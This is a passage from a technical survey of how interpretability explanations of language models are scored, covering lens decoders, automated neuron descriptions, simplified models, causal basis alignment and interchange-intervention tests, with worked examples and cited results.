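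Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when a researcher adds them to its activations. The vectors steered the output, but neither lens could decode the answers from them. In the model where tuning helped most, it raised the share of correct answers among the top 50 decoded tokens from 3.4% to 5.3%. The tuned lens in this study could only rescale each coordinate, so a more flexible decoder might have succeeded. Still, a researcher who relied on either lens would have dismissed vectors that affect the model's output.

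### Descriptions of single neurons

Explanations in words need a different procedure, since a sentence doesn't output numbers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, solved this by having a second model act on the sentence. GPT-4 saw texts along with a GPT-2 XL neuron's activations on them and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. The simulation score is

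score = correlation(simulated activations, real activations)

OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons. In its summary of the project, it acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that they account for most of the neuron's strongest activity. It also warned that even these descriptions might do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe correlations rather than mechanisms.

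Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-tested 300 of the descriptions that scored 0.8 or more for precision (how often the neuron fires on text that fits its description) and recall (how much of the text that makes it fire fits the description). In an example from EleutherAI, a research group, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" then has high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but low recall.

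Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons' causal effects. For neurons that supposedly represent years, they would patch the activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" and check whether the model answered 2001. They did this with groups of neurons, ranked by the scores of the matching descriptions.

| Test | Result for high-scoring descriptions | Comparison |
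|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | At least 0.8 | Most of the 307,200 neurons scored poorly |
| Precision | 0.64 | – |
| Recall | 0.50 | – |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.56 | 0.00 for descriptions paired with random neurons |
| Effect of swapping activations | About the same as random neurons on most tasks | Much larger for neurons chosen by how well they track the relevant words |

The descriptions clearly weren't random, but they were wrong often enough to be risky to rely on. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Within this group, a higher simulation score was not associated with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1).

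Huang and colleagues explain the gap by how the simulation score samples text. It used ten excerpts per neuron, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the description says "2000 and 2001". Only an excerpt containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If a fraction n of all excerpts contain it, the chance of catching the error is

1 − (1 − n)^5 ≈ 5n

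If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about half the years it names.

The failed causal test measured something that GPT-4's descriptions did not cover. They described what activates a neuron, and OpenAI said that they left out downstream effects. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes descriptions of this kind from descriptions of what a feature contributes to the output. Huang and colleagues also found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so part of the problem may lie in treating single neurons as the unit of explanation. The failed test still shows that a high simulation score is not a sound basis for choosing which neurons to edit.

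### Automated descriptions since then

Most later work describes the features found by sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features with only a few active at a time. Better features have not removed the problems with scoring. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) summarises several critiques, including Heap and colleagues' finding that descriptions score about as well when the underlying transformer has random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that random baselines match trained autoencoders. The scores therefore fail to beat null baselines in the sense used earlier.

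McCann objects that a description can be accurate without identifying the feature. He reanalysed labels that experts had written for 722 features of two small language models and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them, across 18 layers. Simulation and prediction scores can't reveal this overlap, because they are calculated by testing each label only against its own feature. McCann proposes also testing whether a judge who reads the description can distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that activate a similar one. A label that fits both equally well would score around 0.5, which is chance.

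Two features in different layers may both respond to plural nouns, in which case the shared label is correct for each. But a claim that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" for something is ambiguous, since up to 101 features fit that description. McCann's data are human labels. He expects automated labels to collide at least as often, which is plausible, but he didn't test it.

A newer approach trains a language model to read activations directly and answer questions about them. Barez and colleagues warn that such a model may reconstruct the original input from the activations and then infer a likely explanation from that text, a failure they describe as severe and common in existing systems. The model can then give the right answer without analysing how the network produced its output. The tuned lens has the same problem, with a less capable decoder.

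### Simplified models on new data

Some researchers explain a network by simplifying it until they can understand what is left. They can then compare the simplified version's outputs with the original's. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether agreement on familiar data carries over to new data.

Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. An attention head sets how much one position draws on others by comparing its query vector with their key vectors. The researchers simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. With four directions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on bracket patterns seen in training.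 On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model deviated considerably from it, so relying on the simplification would lead someone to underestimate how well the network generalises.

The simplified vectors seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the network needs on harder inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen et al., 2024) shows how this can happen when a feature matters a great deal to a network but accounts for little of the variation in its activations. In an experiment with a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two directions of greatest variation still let the network identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until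 at least four directions were kept.

Simplifying can also make a network look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to give all its attention to the single highest-scoring position. This simplified version matched the original on new bracket patterns of ordinary depth. On deeper nesting than in training, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better. So a simplified version that matches the original on one kind of new data may not match it on another.

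A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The worst case was a head that appears to copy earlier text. Simplifying it lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for programming languages the model had not seen. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

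These models are tiny, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might also close some of the gap. But researchers can only include kinds of data someone has thought of, and explanations are often most useful for predicting what happens in situations nobody has tested.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a network misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts. The explanation "it never misbehaves" is correct for 99.5% of them. A rival explanation is that the network misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Out of 10,000 prompts, 50 of which cause misbehaviour, this rule correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 100 others.

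| Explanation | Overall agreement | Misbehaviour caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never misbehaves | 99.5% | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| It misbehaves when the phrase appears | 98.95% | 45 of 50 | 100 |

The explanation that has found most of the problem gets the lower score. The reason is that overall agreement is a weighted average. If r is the share of rare cases,

overall = (1 − r) · (agreement on common cases) + r · (agreement on rare cases)

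Agreement on common cases can't exceed 1, so an overall score of A guarantees only that

agreement on rare cases ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/r

With r = 0.005, an explanation can score 99.5% overall and still score 0% on the rare cases. An overall score of 99.6% guarantees only 20% on the rare cases, and guaranteeing 90% requires an overall score of at least 99.95%.

Averaging KL divergence over all prompts hides the same failure. An explanation that gives every prompt a 0.5% chance of misbehaviour can't distinguish any prompt from any other. If the network always misbehaves on the 50 prompts and never on the rest, the explanation's average divergence is only 0.045 bits, even though its divergence on the 50 prompts is 7.6 bits.

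### What to report instead

Agreement on rare cases needs to be reported separately, preferably as recall and precision, because one number can't show both missed cases and false alarms. Bounding the failure rate below about 1% takes 300 rare cases with no failures. If they make up 0.5% of prompts, a researcher would have to draw about 60,000 random prompts to find that many. Deliberately collecting prompts that cause misbehaviour takes much less work, but the result then applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody already knows how to produce.

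Agreement on shifted data is most informative where competing explanations make different predictions. Friedman and colleagues set a good example in their bracket experiments by reporting results for new patterns and greater depth separately, along with the original network's accuracy on each. Pooling these results would have hidden that different simplifications fail on different kinds of data.

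Neither kind of data can distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every possible input, as the two explanations of the toy network do. A claim about how a network works therefore needs a separate score for how well the explanation matches the network under intervention.

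## Do the explanation and the network depend on the same directions?

A decoder can match a network's outputs while relying on parts of the activation that the network ignores. Belrose and colleagues devised a test for this, called causal basis alignment, for their tuned lens. It erases one direction of the activation at a time and compares how far and which way the decoder's and the network's outputs move.

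### Erasing one direction at a time

Their method, causal basis extraction, starts with a rule for erasing a direction. To erase a unit vector v from an activation h, the researcher sets the component along v to its average over the dataset and leaves the rest alone. If μ is the average activation, the result is

r(h, v) = h − ((h − μ) · v) v

The influence of v on a function f is the average KL divergence between f's outputs before and after the erasure:

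σ(v; f) = average over h of KL(f(h) ‖ f(r(h, v)))

The test then has four steps:

1. Search for the unit vector with the greatest influence on the decoder.
2. Search again among vectors at right angles to those already found, and repeat.
3. Erase each of these vectors from the network's own activations at that layer, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in the network's output in the same way.
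4. Compare the two sets of influences.

Suppose an activation consists of three independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The next word must be "is", "are", "was" or "were". The decoder uses the first number to choose between singular and plural, with 90% confidence, and the second to choose between past and present, with 80% confidence. The network also uses the first number for singular and plural, but it takes the tense from the third. A decoder could learn to use the second number for tense if the second and third always matched in its training data.

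Each number averages zero, so erasing the first one leaves the decoder with even odds between singular and plural. The influence is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The same calculation for an 80% choice gives 0.28 bits.

| Direction erased | Influence on the decoder | Influence on the network |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Second number | 0.28 bits | 0 |
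| Third number | 0 | 0.28 bits |

The decoder is unfaithful about the second number, which the network doesn't use. It is incomplete about the third, which the network does use.

Belrose and colleagues ran the test on the tuned lens at layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M. The directions' influence on the lens had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89 with their influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, unlike the second number in the example.

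The network was more sensitive than the lens, however. Erasing a direction always changed the network's output by at least 0.002 bits on average, even if the lens barely used that direction. The result therefore supports the claim that the network relies on the directions the lens relies on, but the lens may still miss other directions the network uses. To check for these, a researcher could run the search on the network first and then test how erasing the directions it finds affects the lens.

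Some of the model's extra sensitivity may come from the set-up. Belrose and colleagues erased each direction at every token position at once. The model's attention heads carry information between positions, so its output at one position also reflects the erasures at earlier positions. The lens reads one position at a time, so this effect doesn't appear in its output.

The correlation of 0.89 would also be easier to interpret with a null baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and erasing a high-variance direction tends to disturb almost any function of the activation, so even a poor decoder might get a positive correlation. Repeating the test on a lens for a network with random weights would show how much of the score comes from this effect.

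The search also takes a lot of compute, because it finds directions one by one. It isn't guaranteed to find the best direction at each step, so later directions are sometimes more influential than earlier ones.

### Do the outputs move the same way?

A direction may have the same influence on the decoder and the network even if erasing it makes the decoder favour "dog" and the network favour "cat", because influence measures only the size of the change in output. Belrose and colleagues therefore added a second measure, stimulus-response alignment, which compares the change in the decoder's output after an intervention (the stimulus) with the change in the network's output (the response).

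They compare the two with a version of cosine similarity for probability distributions, named after the statistician John Aitchison. For each token, let s be the change in log-probability in the decoder and r the change in the network, and let w be the probability the network gave the token before the intervention. After subtracting the w-weighted average from each set of changes,

similarity = Σ w·s·r / √(Σ w·s² · Σ w·r²)

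A score of 1 means the outputs changed in the same direction, 0 means the changes were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite. The weights stop thousands of very unlikely tokens from dominating the result.

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "fish" 0.2. An intervention changes the decoder's log-probabilities by +1, −1 and 0, apart from a constant that the subtraction removes. If the network's log-probabilities change by +0.5, −0.5 and 0, the similarity is 1, because the measure ignores the size of the changes. If they change by +1, 0 and −1, so that "fish" falls most instead of "cat", the similarity is about 0.65.

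For this test, Belrose and colleagues used a gentler intervention than erasure. At each layer, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another random text, one token position at a time. On Pythia 160M, alignment increased towards the later layers, which is unsurprising because fewer layers remain in which the network could do something different from the lens. Alignment was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, but each lens was tested on its own ten directions, so the interventions were not identical.

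### A lens that scores higher on both measures

Li and Janson (2024) reran both tests in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* to compare the tuned lens with their own optimal constant attention (OCA) lens. The OCA lens keeps the network's MLPs after the layer under study but replaces the output of each later attention layer, at the last token position, with a constant chosen to keep the final output as close as possible to the original. The lens therefore can't receive new information from earlier tokens after the layer under study.

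They worried that the tuned lens uses clues in an activation to infer information that the network itself only brings in later, by attending to other parts of the text.

Li and Janson found the original search expensive and unstable, so they approximated it using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions that a matrix stretches most. They applied it to the lens's matrix multiplied by the square root of the activations' covariance, which favours directions that both vary a lot and affect the lens. For the OCA lens, which isn't linear, they first fitted a linear map to it. They then erased directions drawn at random from each list and calculated two scores:

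- **Magnitude correlation:** the correlation, across erased directions, between the average change in the lens's output and the average change in the network's.
- **Direction similarity:** the average Aitchison similarity between the two changes.

The OCA lens did better on both scores at every layer, and the results were similar for other kinds of intervention.

This shows that the tuned lens's scores can be improved, and it fits the worry about clues to later information. But those clues may not be the cause, because the OCA lens also has the advantage of using the network's own MLPs. In the extreme case, a "lens" made of all the remaining layers would score perfectly on both measures and explain nothing. A lens that beats another also isn't necessarily faithful enough for any particular purpose, and it may not use everything the network uses.

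### A lens built from causal effects

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They don't train their Jacobian lens (J-lens) to match any output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and here each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final residual stream changes as one number in an earlier activation changes. They average this matrix over about a thousand texts, over the position t of the activation, and over the present and all later positions t′:

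J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and texts of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The lens therefore lists the words that an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, which researchers can erase or edit.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer. On one prompt, the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed meaningless fragments in roughly the first 58% of the network.

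They measured this on six kinds of prompt by checking whether the unspoken step appeared among a lens's top k guesses at any layer, for a range of values of k. The Jacobian lens did modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantially better on translation, arithmetic, rhyming and typing errors. The tuned lens failed on word associations and rhymes, where they read the activation at a full stop or a line break. The next token there carries little information about what the model is working out, so predicting it reveals little about the unspoken step.

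A lens can pass both of Belrose and colleagues' tests and still report an answer before the network has computed it, so these findings are compatible with the tuned lens's good results on causal basis alignment. In the question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, erasing the Tchaikovsky direction at a layer that represents "Tchaikovsky" but not yet "Russian" makes the tuned lens less confident in "Russian". It also makes the network less confident, because the network needs the composer to work out the nationality. The direction's influence on the lens matches its influence on the network, and both outputs move the same way, even though the lens reports "Russian" too early. The tests can show that a decoder's prediction depends on the right directions, but not that the decoder describes those directions correctly.

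### Editing the concepts the lens finds

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect the model's output. Erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken step changed the output about twice as much, by KL divergence, as erasing the logit or tuned lens's direction for the same word. The comparison favours the Jacobian lens by design, since its directions come from measurements of how strongly the output responds. A large KL divergence also doesn't show that the output changed in the way the explanation predicts.

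Exchanging one concept for another is a better test, because it predicts a specific new answer. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the directions for the original and replacement concepts, V⁺ its pseudoinverse, and c = V⁺h the activation's coordinates along them, the edit is

h_new = h + V(c with its two entries exchanged − c)

Everything outside those two directions stays the same. In one example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the output to "6".

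The table gives the share of trials in which the predicted answer became the model's top choice. For some trials, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to find each concept's direction: they took the difference between average activations on prompts that implied the concept and prompts that didn't. They then split this direction into a part made from a few Jacobian lens directions and a remainder.

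| What they exchanged | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions, 50 two-step questions | 54% (Claude Haiku 4.5), 70% (Sonnet 4.5), 70% (Opus 4.5) |
| Jacobian lens directions, 90 two-step questions | 60% |
| The Jacobian lens part of the separate direction, same 90 | 61% |
| The remainder, same 90 | 28% |
| The remainder, with the Jacobian lens part held at its normal value | 6% |
| Jacobian lens directions, 192 trials with 16 kinds of question | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

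The separate directions are the most persuasive part of this evidence because they were found without the lens. The Jacobian lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of their variance but produced most of their effect. However, many exchanges failed, especially where the original concept was only weakly present. Exchanges worked well for countries but badly for numbers.

The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the exchange would edit the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging the intermediate concept with exchanging the answer itself at different depths. Exchanging the concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

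The Jacobian lens doesn't capture everything the model uses, as Gurnee and colleagues show. When they exchanged "Spanish" for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it had information about the language that the edit did not change. A list of words from the lens is therefore a partial account of what the model represents, and a word's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

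### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Whether the Jacobian lens deserves to be called causal is a matter of dispute. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that if activations follow a normal distribution, the average Jacobian of a function f is exactly

average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope from an ordinary least-squares regression, which can be computed from observed activations and outputs alone. So under this condition, averaging causal effects and fitting a correlation give the same matrix.

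Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The equation also treats the output as a function of one activation, but a transformer's output depends on activations at many positions. Suppose the activation at one word correlates with a fact stored at another word, and a later layer copies that fact into the output. A regression on the first activation will attribute the fact's effect on the output to that activation, but the Jacobian won't, because changing the activation has no effect on the copied fact. Li and Janson worried about this kind of clue, so the distinction between regression and the Jacobian still matters in practice.

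Yan and colleagues also derived two errors that come from treating the average Jacobian as the best linear readout, one because the network is not linear and the other because activations are not normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest at layers far from the output, which may explain why the lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. They also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the measured effects, and that averaging over only the top 10–20% of positions made the lens considerably better at finding intermediate concepts.

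An average of many Jacobians may not resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here, a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ is how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c is how consistent it is across contexts. Both consistencies range from 0 to 1.

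Suppose one direction has an effect of size 1, but pushes the output one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half. These effects cancel, so its strength under the lens is 0. A second direction with a steady effect of 0.3 has a strength of 0.3, so it ranks higher even though the first has a larger effect on any given input. Applying causal basis extraction to the network itself would avoid this problem, because KL divergences are never negative and cannot cancel.

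In tests on four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens's directions were more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts. But the lens's directions didn't always have larger effects than simpler alternatives. In Qwen3-14B, the directions along which activations vary most had effects just as large from about the sixth direction onwards.

### Attempts to replicate the results

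Anthropic published invited commentaries from outside researchers, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found the evidence from multi-step reasoning compelling. But on some of the Qwen prompts, he noted, exchanging the answer worked about as well as exchanging the intermediate concept, which weakens the reply to the objection about "spider" and "8" for those prompts. He recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects both misses and false positives.

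*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) made a smaller comparison, using Minerva-7B and prompts on which the model holds back something it knows. In the early layers, the Jacobian lens alone detected six such prompts and the logit lens alone detected four, a difference the paper treats as noise. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens alone detected four and the logit lens alone detected none. This matches Anthropic's finding, but if each lens were equally likely to detect a prompt that the other missed, all four would favor the same lens one time in eight.

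The failed replication on GPT-2, posted on LessWrong, measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Using more text to build the Jacobian lens didn't help. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text improved its ranks in early layers by up to 20 times, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested in GPT-2 small.

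This doesn't contradict Anthropic's paper, since the Jacobian lens also agreed poorly with the output of Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues regard that as a strength, because they didn't design the lens to predict the output.

The post's other test is harder to dismiss. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, even though its formula includes effects on later positions. This may be because it measures which words an activation would make more likely across many contexts, which may not be the words that come next in a particular text. The logit lens is also known to work reasonably well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens had less to correct. Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate steps or edited any activations, so the main causal claims remain untested on small models. Still, the replication is a good reason not to assume that a lens that works on Claude or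 Qwen will work on a much smaller network.

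## Do swapped internal values have the effect the explanation predicts?

A decoder can depend on the right directions and still describe them wrongly. To check the description, a researcher can use it to predict what the network will output after a particular internal value changes, and then make that change. In causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, an algorithm with named intermediate variables is faithful to a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as changing its counterpart in the network.

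Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, express this using an alignment map τ, the function that says which part of an activation stands for which variable. For every input x and every intervention i that τ can translate,

τ(network run on x with i) = algorithm run on τ(x) with τ(i)

A researcher should get the same answer whether they intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

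Researchers don't know in advance which activations represent, say, "equal", so they copy a value from a real run on a source input into a run on a base input. This is called an interchange intervention, or swap, although the value is copied in only one direction.

### Hierarchical equality, worked through

The standard example is a task with four objects, where the answer is "yes" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs, and "no" otherwise. The answer is "yes" for △△□□ (both pairs equal) and △□□○ (neither), and "no" for △△△□ (only the first). The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal, then checks whether the two results match.

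Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that follows this algorithm. In a simplified version, △, □ and ○ are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and the network computes

p = |first − second|

q = |third − fourth|

s = |p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

The network outputs "no" if s is above 0 and "yes" otherwise. The explanation being tested is that p stands for "first pair equal". The base input is △△△□ and the source input is □△△△.

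1. In the base, the first pair is equal and the second isn't, so the algorithm answers "no".
2. In the source, the first pair is not equal.
3. Putting the source's value of "first pair equal" into the base makes both pairs unequal. They now match, so the predicted answer is "yes".
4. In the network, p is 1 on the source and q is 1 on the base. Copying p across gives s = 0 − 1.8, so the network answers "yes", as predicted.

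The network answers "no" to both inputs when left alone, so the swap can't have worked by carrying the source's answer across.

The table lists ten swaps of p, enough to show how to calculate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that come out as predicted. The last column tests a rival explanation, that p stores the first shape and the network later compares it with the second. If so, swapping p should have the same effect as replacing the base's first shape with the source's.

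| Base | Source | Network, no swap | Network, after swap | "First pair equal" predicts | "First shape" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| △△△□ | □△△△ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| △△□□ | ○○△□ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| □△○○ | △△□□ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| □□△○ | ○○△△ | no | no | no | yes |
| △○□△ | □○○○ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ○△△△ | △□□○ | no | no | no | yes |
| ○○○○ | □△○△ | yes | no | no | no |
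| △□○△ | △△○□ | yes | no | no | yes |
| □○△△ | ○□□□ | no | no | no | yes |
| ○□□○ | □□△○ | yes | no | no | no |

"First pair equal" scores 10 out of 10, an IIA of 100%. "First shape" scores 5 out of 10, which is chance level for a yes/no task, even though that algorithm also solves the task perfectly.

A swap that did nothing would also score 50% here, because in half the rows the predicted answer is the one the network gives without a swap. In the extreme case, as Geiger and colleagues point out, using the same input as base and source makes IIA the same as ordinary accuracy. The score of a do-nothing swap is therefore worth reporting next to the IIA. Ten swaps are also very few, since guessing by coin toss would get at least eight right about 5% of the time.

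With three shapes, there are only 81 inputs and 6,561 base–source pairs, so a researcher can test every pair. For a language model, researchers have to test a sample of pairs.

### Learning where a variable is

The hand-built network keeps p in a place of its own. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and swapping individual neurons then gives the wrong result. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" if two inputs are both 1:

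h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

Suppose the explanation is that h₁ holds the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so the explanation predicts "true" after the swap. Copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

But the explanation has the right variable and is wrong only about where it is stored, because the network has rotated its inputs by 20°. Rotating the activations back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base and rotating forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the output is "true".

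Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Then Rᵀh reads off k rotated coordinates of an activation h, and the swap is

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

Everything outside those k coordinates keeps its base value. Training adjusts R, and nothing else, to minimise

average over pairs of −log(probability the network gives the predicted answer after the swap)

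Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks trained to solve hierarchical equality. These are the interchange intervention accuracies (IIAs) for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates per variable.

| Explanation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of both pairs | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the first pair only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

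Layer 1 fits the two-equalities algorithm perfectly, but by layer 3 the score falls to chance, presumably because the network has already merged the two relations into an answer. Without a rotation, the best alignment found for layer 1 scored only 0.73, so a researcher who swapped individual neurons would probably have rejected a correct explanation.

These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs. Memorisation seems unlikely with 640,000 pairs and such a small matrix, but larger models need a stricter test.

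### Choices the tester makes

The researcher has to pick a layer and, in a transformer, a token position for the swap. A failure at one layer is not evidence about the others, and if the researcher tests many layers and picks the best, its result will look a little better than it should.

The result also depends on k, the size of the subspace. In the network above, increasing k from one coordinate per variable to eight raised IIA at layer 1 from 0.88 to 1.00. But more coordinates make it easier for the search to find a swap that works for the wrong reason, which happened even in random networks when their layers were very wide. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size during training through a soft mask over the rotated coordinates.

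The choice of input pairs determines how hard the test is. Researchers usually leave out inputs the network gets wrong, so that they don't mistake the network's errors for errors in the explanation. They also need many pairs for which the explanation predicts that the swap will change the answer to the base input.

Finally, because DAS trains R to raise the score, the score should be measured on data not used in training. New pairings of familiar inputs are the weakest test. New inputs are a stronger one, and so are values of the variable that never appeared in training (for example, October, if all pairs involving it were held out).

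*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic in two versions of a language model. For every pair of problems, the swap should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would score zero. One version gave the exact predicted answer on 1.6% of held-out problems, and the other on 12.5%. Scores were also low on the problems used to choose between training runs (3.1% and 9.4%), so poor generalization doesn't explain the held-out results. The models may still use a carry that is located elsewhere or takes a form that no rotation isolates.

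### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper's explanation is that the model does ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. A natural alternative is that the model rotates six steps around a circle from August, since earlier work had found that language models represent months in a circle.

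They looked for the input month, the offset (such as six) and the output month at the last token. Swapping the input month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. They sampled 4,096 pairs of correctly answered prompts, trained on 3,584 and tested on the other 512, and did the same for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The table gives test IIAs around the MLP in layer 18. For addition, the "input" and "offset" are the two numbers being added.

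| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the input month falls by about 80 percentage points after the MLP, which suggests that this MLP combines the month and the offset. Guessing among the twelve months would give an IIA of about 8%.

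The scores are probably a little too high. Feucht and colleagues chose the subspace size by its IIA on the test pairs. Almost every prompt in the test pairs must also have appeared in training pairs, because the model answers only about 188 of the 288 month prompts correctly.

A bigger limitation is that the table can't be used to choose between the two explanations. Both include an input month, an offset and an output month, so both predict these results. They differ on what the model represents between input and output. "Two months after January" and "three months after December" are both March, so they share a point on the circle in one explanation but have different sums, 3 and 15, in the other.

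Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching from month questions into addition prompts, using the subspaces DAS had found for the two tasks' outputs. The patch made the model output the predicted sum, such as 14 for "six months after August", more than 60% of the time (counting answers off by exactly 100, such as 114), and never a month. If the model rotated around a circle, the patched value would contain February and no 14. Prompts with the same month but different sums produced different numbers. Patching in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching.

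Two other results favour addition. The model was right every time the sum was 12 or less but only 55% of the time when the sum wrapped past December, and on a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month. Circular structure for the output month didn't appear at the last token until layers 22–25, but the output could already be swapped at layer 18.

The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The patching results fit the explanation only if Monday counted as 5 rather than 1. Feucht and colleagues adopted this shift after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, and they tested only one model.

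### What a perfect score leaves open

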